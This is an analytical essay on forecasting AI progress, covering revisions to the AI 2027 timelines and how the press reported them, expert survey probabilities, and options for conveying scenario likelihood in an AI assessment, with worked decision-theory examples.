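The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, a co-author, called it "an 80th percentile fast scenario" in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, meaning there was roughly a one in five chance that AI would progress at least that quickly.

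The mode and median differ when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. In an invented example, someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029, and 48% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 26%, and the median is 2029.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. His median moved to 2028 before publication, but they kept 2027 because it was still his mode and, as Alexander admitted, because it would have been annoying to change. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said a vaguer scenario would have been more likely to come true but less useful, so the team tried to make theirs as plausible as it could be at its level of detail. Morgan and Keith's criticism of the SRES storylines applies here too, because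 readers tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail.

The caveats were easy to miss in the press. The New York Times published Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Ross Douthat's introduction said that a "machine god" may be with us by 2027. Early in the conversation, Kokotajlo said that this was one scenario, that progress could be faster or slower, and that he now expected something more like 2028.

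Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario that May while discussing an AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian article. His remark suggests that he knew of the scenario, but it doesn't show that the US government planned around it. There is no clear AI counterpart to Risky Business, the American study that built its economic analysis on RCP8.5. Antena 3 also reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the AI scenario a work of fiction.

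### How the press reported the new dates

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates, and news stories followed. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Croatia's Bug said in its headline, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. He had not predicted this, since even in the scenario's worst ending people survive into the 2030s.

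The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It said that several newspapers had compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of a new one, which made the delay look longer than it was. Some had also attributed the default dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's estimates.

| AGI forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
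|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

Bug instead gave 2027 as the original date for superintelligence and 2034 as the new one. The newspapers were right that the authors now expected slower progress. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his estimate was now "around 2030". But Bug's subheading, "AI destruction is no longer predicted", implied that the authors had withdrawn the prediction, when they had only moved it to a later date.

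In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that most qualitative predictions were on schedule, but quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that slower pace, automated programming would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, which moves it from early 2027 to early 2028. This is a rough estimate, because progress in the scenario accelerates.

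Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. Both had assumed that METR's time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. In response to new models, Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and so lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

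In January the press reported that the forecast date had moved later, but by April it had moved about a year and a half closer. Anyone who took the January stories as a reason to stop preparing for fast progress would have been reacting to a normal revision. By November, headlines were suggesting an earlier arrival instead. *'I was seriously wrong'*, a Defense One article (Croxton, 2026), reported experts saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" gives only the early end of someone's range, so a headline like this can be accurate and still lead readers to expect superintelligent AI far too early.

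### GPT-5 and the idea of a plateau

The best-known case of dismissal followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed many people who expected a larger advance. Within days David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on social media that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, asked in the New Yorker whether AI might improve little from there.

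The time horizon on METR's software tasks more than tripled in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is strong evidence against the view that programming ability plateaued in August 2025. It is weaker evidence against Sacks, because he was mainly disputing that one company's model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He pointed out that the leading models performed about equally well, and that could stay true even if they all improved quickly.

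A disappointing release is still some evidence of slower progress. Suppose someone gives fast progress a 20% chance, and thinks a disappointing flagship model has a 40% chance of appearing if progress is fast and an 80% chance if it is not. After such a release, the probability of fast progress should fall to:

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 11%

The release nearly halves the probability. If the next few models' results are three times as likely under fast progress as otherwise, the probability rises to 27%, higher than where it started. Kokotajlo's revisions were similarly moderate. His median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 that August.

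Sacks and Newport were prominent, but two reactions can't show how many officials dismissed the faster scenarios. Identifying plans that assume a plateau without saying so is even harder. An ordinary forecast of economic growth, for example, may not assume a plateau. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists who, on average, gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The economists' median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5%, only a little above the usual official and private projections. They expected businesses to adopt AI slowly and other factors, such as an ageing population, to hold growth back.

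The economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 was 3.3% even if AI progress were rapid. If we treat the economists' medians as averages and use their 14% chance of rapid progress, growth without it would be about 2.4%. Raising that chance to 50% would raise expected growth only to about 2.8%. A finance ministry's growth figure therefore reveals very little about how much AI progress the ministry assumes. A staffing plan or a safety rule would reveal more, because the people writing it have to decide which tasks they expect AI to do.

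### What summaries kept of the 2030 range

The *International AI Safety Report* presents the OECD's four scenarios for 2030 as plausible and gives none of them a probability. Most people who hear of this range will learn about it from someone else's summary. Four summaries of the report show how the range can be presented.

| Summary | What remains of the range |
|---|---|
| Australian government | AI could "slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically" |
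| Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm | All four scenarios, each with a short description |
| CADE, a digital-policy project | Progress could "slow, plateau, or accelerate" |
| Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog | Nothing about 2030 |

The Australian page on the report by Bengio and colleagues keeps all the directions progress could take in one sentence and says policymakers should prepare for the uncertainty. The Trowers & Hamlins summary keeps the most detail and the word "plausible". It also repeats the estimate that the complexity of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. A client who wants a single future could easily extend that trend and settle on "progress continues", although the summary does not recommend doing so.

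CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* drops the scenario in which progress simply continues, leaving readers with only a slowdown and an acceleration. This was probably just a result of shortening the sentence, but the missing scenario is one of the two closest to what the OECD's experts expected.

Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, has a section whose heading asks how AI's capabilities might change. The section describes what AI systems can and can't do now, and notes that agents complement people instead of replacing them "for now". It doesn't cover 2030. Inside Privacy does not claim that progress will stall, but a company lawyer who relied on the section would have only current AI to plan for, and could end up planning for what is in practice the OECD's "progress stalls" scenario.

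None of the four summaries names a most likely scenario or treats the scenarios as equally likely. The summaries in this small sample left out some scenarios but did not add false probabilities. The sample includes no major newspaper, though, and the report is less than a year old. RCP8.5 came to be known as "business as usual" over many years, as researchers built studies on it and other people cited those studies.

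### What forecasters say when asked for odds

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can write prize-worthy books and shorten years of research to months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it doesn't have to be in use yet.

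The Forecasting Research Institute first asked about these scenarios in 2025, in a survey that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute says the panel, known as LEAP, has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the 23% figure as the odds that experts gave to the technology companies' timeline.

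Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that respondents had forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. That percentage is not the probability of the scenario, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

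The difference can be large. In an example adapted from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a respondent expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. If she gives rapid progress a probability p, the share she should predict is:

share = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

If p is 23%, the share is 36%. Conversely, an answer of 23% would mean that she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. But at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and others may have given their own probability instead, so nobody can convert the published average into the experts' actual odds.

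The institute corrected its wording, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". The institute's researchers chose this unusual question because in 2030 they can count the panel's votes and score each forecast against them, even if people still disagree about how fast progress was. titotal accepted this reason but also wanted the survey to ask experts directly for their own probabilities.

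In their later survey, from October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues did ask for the probability of each scenario. They still defined the outcome as the scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, so respondents who distrusted the panel might not have given exactly their own views. The table shows each group's average, with the range of the middle half of its answers in brackets.

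| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 39% (17–60) | 47% (32–65) | 14% (7–20) |
| 38 superforecasters | 45% (30–66) | 42% (30–55) | 13% (5–15) |
| 401 members of the public | 41% (20–60) | 41% (30–55) | 18% (5–25) |

The study also included 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations. The middle half of their answers ranged from 17% to 60% for slow progress and from 5% to 20% for rapid progress. They too thought rapid progress was the least likely of the three scenarios.

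These answers fit neither mistake. Respondents gave rapid progress a 14% chance, so they did not expect it, but that is far too high to ignore when the consequences could be severe. They also did not treat the three scenarios as equally likely, which would have given rapid progress 33%. *AI 2027* reaches superintelligence nearly three years before the survey's deadline, so a respondent who gave rapid progress 14% should give the pace of *AI 2027* less.

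Individual forecasts varied widely around the averages. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. Across all the questions in the LEAP survey, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Asking more experts would make the average more stable, but it would not reduce the disagreement or the uncertainty.

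These numbers also don't provide weights for the OECD's scenarios. Bouchard's main complaint was that "slow" already assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that the survey had no option for a stall. One of the report's authors replied that anyone expecting less progress could choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. The 39% that economists gave to "slow" therefore covers everything from a complete stall to the progress "slow" describes, and can't be divided between the OECD's "stalls" and "slows" without asking them again. The Forecasting Research Institute has since widened its questions, and its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) asked panellists when rapid progress would arrive.

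These forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two widely used tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. More recently, the institute concluded from new benchmark results that its median expert was still underestimating progress.

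This record supports giving rapid progress a somewhat higher probability than the economists' 14%, but it doesn't show how much higher. Benchmarks measure the sort of well-defined problem on which AI has improved fastest, whereas the "rapid" scenario also requires cheap, reliable robots that can work in any home or factory. A forecaster could therefore be far too pessimistic about mathematics and still be right about robots.

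## Ways for an AI assessment to convey likelihood

An AI assessment can present scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely each one is, rank their likelihood in words, or give them probabilities. Climate researchers have argued about all three options, but AI capability differs from emissions in ways that affect which option makes sense.

### How AI capability differs from emissions

SRES covered a century, while the OECD's scenarios end in 2030, about four years from now. A shorter span leaves less time for developments that nobody has imagined, which strengthens the case for probabilities. But AI changes much faster than emissions do. Energy-related emissions have grown by an average of 1.7% a year since the middle of the nineteenth century, a rate at which they double about two and a half times in a century. In the OECD's "continues" scenario, the length of software tasks AI systems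 can complete doubles eight times in 56 months. Four years of AI progress may therefore be as hard to forecast as a century of emissions.

People can also score AI forecasts soon. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so someone who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and the four OECD scenarios will produce only one result, in 2030. But a panel that also answered 40 narrower questions a year would have 160 scored forecasts after four years. This is a strong argument for publishing short-term probabilities, and it doesn't apply to forecasts of emissions in 2100.

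The argument is weaker for broad questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and that forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. (RAND, an American research organisation, published their study. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked the work.)

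Another problem is that tests of AI become less useful as models improve, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide will still be a tonne in 2100. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test hardly distinguished between them. A forecast of the best MMLU score in 2030 would be easy to get right but useless. Developers can also tune a model to a test, as Meta did when it submitted a special version of Llama 4 to a public ranking. These problems weaken the case for probabilities, because a forecast needs an outcome that people will still be able to measure. Forecasters can ask about real tasks instead, such as a month-long software project, but somebody has to design and pay for the test.

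AI researchers also have no accepted way to calculate capability from its causes. Climate researchers can split emissions into the factors of the Kaya identity and then use physics to estimate the warming. The nearest equivalent in AI is "scaling laws", which relate a model's size, training data and computing power to its performance. Hobbs and colleagues describe these as trends in past data, "not immutable rules", and think that larger models might keep getting better at predicting text without gaining economically useful abilities. Even the causes of past gains are uncertain, as they cite an estimate that better algorithms produced between 5% and 40% of the gains from 2012 to 2023. An AI panel therefore can't ask experts about the inputs and use a model to calculate the rest, as the MIT group did for emissions. It has to ask about capability more directly, so its probabilities will depend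 more on who sits on the panel.

AI developers keep much of the relevant evidence private. Outsiders do not know how much computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-5, for example, so they can't tell whether the model's disappointing reception is evidence about scaling. Sarma and colleagues note that the best data on how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as companies' internal productivity records, are also private. An outside panel's probabilities will be less accurate as a result. But most readers know even less than the panel does. If developers gave its members confidential access, the secrecy would be a reason to want their probabilities, which could convey something about evidence they were not free to publish.

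Finally, AI progress depends on policy and investment, as emissions do. This favours conditional probabilities over a single unconditional one, for the reasons raised in the 2001 dispute. But while a forecast of high emissions may lead governments to prevent them, a forecast of fast AI progress may attract money and staff that make it faster. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the pace of improvement in computer chips that the industry adopted as a shared plan. An AI panel would have to consider this effect before publishing a high probability of rapid progress, although a vivid scenario without a probability can attract investors too.

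### Options without numbers

The CMIP7 scenarios have no probabilities attached, but each has a stated purpose. "High" is for exploring the risks if the world does very little about climate change, "medium" shows the consequences of current policies, and "low-to-negative" helps researchers study whether the effects of warming can be reversed. An AI assessment could also state a purpose for each scenario. "Stalls" could be for testing whether a government's investment in AI would still pay off if the systems got no better, and "accelerates" for testing its emergency powers.

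This option requires the authors to know their users, but not to agree on any likelihoods. It also resembles military planning, where, as Sarma and colleagues observe, defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first deciding how likely it is.

Readers may ignore the stated purpose, as many did with RCP8.5. Stating a purpose also doesn't help a government choose between the four scenarios if it can't afford to prepare for all of them. And some official procedures require a likelihood. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's National Security Risk Assessment requires an estimate of likelihood for each risk. The assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Officials can't enter a scenario without a likelihood into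 such a system, so in practice the government may treat the scenario's probability as zero.

A verbal ranking gives readers slightly more information. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect people to judge the highest and lowest CMIP7 scenarios less likely than those in between. Experts writing an AI assessment might similarly state that "slows" and "continues" are each more likely than either extreme. They would have to agree only on the order, which is much easier than agreeing on numbers.

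The ranking does limit the probabilities. If "slows" and "continues" are each more likely than "accelerates", the chance of "accelerates" must be below one third, because the three probabilities can't total more than 100%. But it could be 30% or 0.1%, which call for very different preparations. Words with fixed numerical meanings, such as the IPCC's "very unlikely" for 0 to 10%, would narrow the range, although the assessment would then include probabilities. A ranking may also lead readers to treat the highest-ranked scenario as the forecast.

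### Options with numbers

To publish elicited probabilities, an assessment team has to choose a panel, define each outcome precisely, and ask the members for their own probabilities. The answers depend heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The outcomes sound similar, but full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. Even for the same outcome, different ways of asking can shift the date by 10 to 15 years. A careful team would therefore test several wordings and publish the results of each.

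An assessment should also show how widely the experts' answers vary. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a panel gives "accelerates" a 2% chance and the other half gives it 40%. The average is 21%, which nobody on the panel believes. Readers who see only that average will think the experts agree on a moderate risk. Showing all the answers lets readers ask why the two groups disagree. Sarma and colleagues add that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy. An assessment can avoid that choice by reporting the groups separately, as recent surveys have done.

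This option gives users a number for their calculations and lets others check the panel's record. But the spread of estimates shows only how much the panel's members disagree, and they may all be making the same mistake. Experts and superforecasters, for instance, both expected AI to take longer than it did to win a mathematics gold medal.

#### Probabilities that depend on policy or investment

A government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking forecasters what would happen under different policies or levels of investment. In another invented example, a panel gives "accelerates" a 12% chance if investment in AI keeps growing and a 3% chance if it falls. The panel supplies the technical judgement, and users can weight the two cases by their own view of politics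 and markets. A user who thinks the two cases equally likely gets an overall chance of 7.5%, and one who gives continued growth a 20% chance gets 4.8%.

These figures still don't show what a cut in investment would achieve. Investors spend more when AI is improving quickly, so fast progress and high investment would tend to occur together even if the extra money made little difference. To learn about the effect of a policy, the panel should ask about a decision that doesn't depend on AI progress, such as a legal limit on computing power from a stated date. Nobody can score a forecast whose condition is never met, so the 3% figure will also remain untested if investment keeps growing. Panels have to limit the number of conditions, because five yes-or-no conditions give 32 combinations.

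#### A named trend

An AI assessment could define its reference case as precisely as the CMIP7 designers defined "medium", and put the definition in the name. "Software horizon doubling every seven months from October 2025" is clumsier than "progress continues", but it specifies the measure, rate and starting date, and doesn't cover robots or creative work. Since METR has also measured a doubling time of about four months, the assessment could include both trends to avoid suggesting that only one is normal.

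An AI trend case makes a much stronger assumption than the "Medium" climate scenario, which holds policies constant and uses models to calculate how emissions would change. The trend case holds the rate of improvement itself constant, even though the causes of that improvement may be running out. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that developers had been increasing the computing power used to train models to reason tenfold each year. That power could reach the total available for training in 2026, after which it could grow only about fourfold a year. A trend case is useful for comparison, but readers will be tempted to treat it as a forecast, so the assessment should also state what would have to continue for the trend to hold.

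#### Dated checks

An assessment can also state in advance what to expect under each scenario, and by when. The table shows when the software horizon would pass 40 hours, or one working week, under the rules in the OECD's annex. Those rules start from a horizon of 137 minutes in October 2025.

| Path | When the 50% horizon passes 40 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | Early 2027 |
| "Accelerates" | Late 2027 |
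| "Continues" | Early 2028 |
| "Slows" | Mid-2029 |
| "Stalls" | Never |

This check could separate "slows" from the faster scenarios, but "accelerates" and "continues" are only about four months apart, too close to distinguish given the measurement uncertainty. To tell them apart, METR would have to see whether the doubling time itself was getting shorter. The starting point is also out of date. A 40-hour horizon is too long for METR's current tasks to measure reliably, so whoever sets a check like this has to make sure that someone builds the test for it.

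Software tasks alone can't show which scenario is right, so an assessment would need checks for other abilities too. Hobbs and colleagues project that the time horizon for using a computer by sight will be three minutes in 2030 if progress stalls and three hours if it slows. A system that could do half-hour tasks of this kind would rule out their stalling projection for computer use, regardless of progress in programming.

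There is less agreement about what should happen when AI passes a check. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions when AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or when they substantially automate more than half of AI research. But they advise against automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagree about what such a milestone means once it is reached. Mengesha and colleagues likewise warn that disputes over whether a system has crossed a threshold can block coordinated action. It seems safer for a passed check to trigger a new estimate of the probabilities by a fixed deadline, and for governments to decide separately how to respond. That takes longer than an automatic response, which could matter if progress is very fast.

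### Starting from the decision

The options so far begin with the scenarios, but Lempert and colleagues describe a method, robust decision making, that begins with the choices available to a decision-maker. They contrast it with "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on probabilities and analysts then rank policies by their expected results.

In robust decision making, an analyst lists the possible policies and uses a computer model to see how each performs in many different futures. The analyst then looks for what the futures where a policy does badly have in common, so that decision-makers can look for a cheap way to protect themselves in those cases. A robust policy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is rarely the best.

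The analyst considers probabilities last, by asking how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify choosing another policy. In a 2002 study by Lempert and Schlesinger, the best choice of near-term emissions cuts depended on two probabilities, that of severe damage from climate change and that of a highly variable climate. The other uncertainties they considered made little difference. Experts advising on that choice could therefore have concentrated on those two probabilities and left the other uncertainties unsettled.

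Lempert and colleagues think predict-then-act is probably more useful than the robust method when science can define the limits of a problem rigorously, or when there are few ways to hedge. AI progress is full of surprises, and some hedges are available, such as training officials to evaluate AI systems, so the robust method seems well suited to it. But the full method needs a model to calculate how each policy would perform, and no such model is widely accepted for AI.

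Mengesha and colleagues used human judgement instead. They considered four threats: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each threat they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and collected scenarios for all eight combinations. They did this to keep the scenarios from clustering around their own worries. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios in an earlier American set for emergency planning concerned terrorism. The researchers then rated how much each possible government response would help in each scenario.

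They did not rank the threats by likelihood, because a correct ranking can still lead to the wrong preparations. Britain's risk register put an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with COVID-19.

Their pilot covered only 13 of 65 responses, with at most two ratings each, and they call the results preliminary. Most of the decision rules they tried ranked the responses similarly, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. But when they counted only responses that could stop the crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

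Mengesha and colleagues describe this as planning without weights, but they rank each response by the share of scenarios in which it helps, which gives every scenario equal weight. The ranking therefore depends on how someone divides the possibilities into scenarios. Users can also add their own weights to the table of ratings, so a government could find out which weights would change the ranking, as Lempert and colleagues recommend.

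### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A government can buy a safety measure that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, but only if AI progress accelerates. In the other three OECD scenarios, it gets nothing for its money. If p is the probability of "accelerates", the measure saves 20p on average, so it is worth buying when:

20p > 1, or p > 5%

The government therefore doesn't need to know p exactly. It should buy the measure whether p is 10% or 40%, so experts who disagree about which figure is right can still give the same advice. They only need to agree on whether p is above or below 5%. If p is very close to 5%, the wrong choice loses little on average. At 4%, for example, buying the measure wastes an average of 0.2.

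The government can answer this question with only some of the reporting options. A verbal ranking that puts "accelerates" below 33% is too imprecise. With the conditional figures of 12% and 3% from the earlier example, the measure is worth taking if the government puts the chance that investment will keep growing above 22%. The economists' average of 14% is for a different scenario, "rapid" progress, but the measure would be worth taking even if "accelerates" had only half that probability.

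Other users will have other thresholds. A measure that costs 4 and prevents the same loss is worth taking only if the probability is above 20%, and one that costs 12 only if it is above 60%. Because an assessment has many readers, reporting only whether the probability is above or below 5% isn't enough. A range of 8 to 30% would settle the choice for a user whose threshold is 5% or 60%, but not for one whose threshold is 20%.

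A government could also ignore the probabilities and try to limit its regret. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same scenario. If progress accelerates and the government has done nothing, it loses 20 when it could have lost 1, so its regret is 19. The table adds a third choice, a standby plan that costs 0.3 and reduces the loss from 20 to 8.

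| Choice | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Standby plan | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Full measure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The minimax regret rule selects the choice whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the full measure. If the probability is p, the expected cost is 20p for doing nothing, 0.3 + 8p for the standby plan, and 1 for the full measure. Doing nothing is cheapest when p is below 2.5%, the standby plan between 2.5% and 8.75%, and the full measure above that. At 5%, doing nothing and the full measure have the same expected cost, and the standby plan has a lower one.

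The two methods therefore give different answers whenever the chance of acceleration is below 8.75%. Even at one in a million, minimax regret would favour the full measure. A government that followed this rule for ten unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance, would spend 10 to prevent an expected total loss of 2. The rule can also lead to too little spending. If the full measure cost 12 and there were no standby plan, the largest regret would be 12 for buying it and 8 for doing nothing. The rule would then favour doing nothing even if acceleration were 90% likely.

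Minimax regret makes more sense when a loss would be ruinous, so that averages are a poor guide, or when there is no evidence about the probability. But it still requires a judgment about likelihood, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough for the table. Suppose someone adds a fifth scenario in which the full measure backfires and causes a loss of 30, while the standby plan does no harm. The rule now selects the standby plan, however far-fetched that scenario is.

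The approach of Lempert and colleagues uses both calculations. The regret table shows that the full measure performs tolerably in all four scenarios, since its regret is never more than 1. The probability calculation shows that good evidence that the chance of acceleration is below 8.75% would justify giving the measure up. Experts can argue about that one claim without agreeing on a probability for every scenario.

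### Objections to publishing probabilities

The most common objection to giving a number is false precision. A figure such as 14% looks like a measurement, though it may be the average of guesses from 1% to 50%. Sarma and colleagues rate specific predictions of when AGI will arrive as a weak signal, because such predictions have no track record and depend heavily on their assumptions. An assessment can reduce the problem by publishing rounded ranges and the individual answers behind them. The worked example also shows that users often need only a rough range. Some readers will still quote only the midpoint, just as they leave out other caveats.

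Anchoring is harder to prevent. Once an official panel has published 10%, later forecasters may stay too close to it, so that several estimates look independent when they are not. This is a particular risk in AI because forecasters and developers often know one another and share incentives, which Sarma and colleagues think can lead to correlated errors. Panels can ask members for their answers before any discussion, and recruit some people who have not taken part before. Leaving out probabilities would not remove anchors, because readers may instead start from a company's prediction, a newspaper headline or the label "progress continues".

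Governments, which nominate advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, also have different interests in what such an assessment concludes. If a probability of 5% would commit them to spending money, those that don't want to spend it have a reason to argue for 4%. A number is easier to bargain over than a written description, because negotiators can settle on a figure between their positions.

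But governments can bargain over scenarios too. When they merged two of the SRES scenario groups, they changed the result for anyone who weighted the groups equally. To protect probabilities from bargaining, an assessment could have experts give them independently, publish every answer, and let officials comment but not edit. Reporting the median would also limit any one expert's influence. On a panel of nine, an expert who changes an answer from 10% to 100% raises the average by ten percentage points, but can move the median no further than the next answer up. If governments refused to endorse figures they could not edit, an independent institute could publish them alongside the official scenarios. The figures would have less authority, but readers could still use them.
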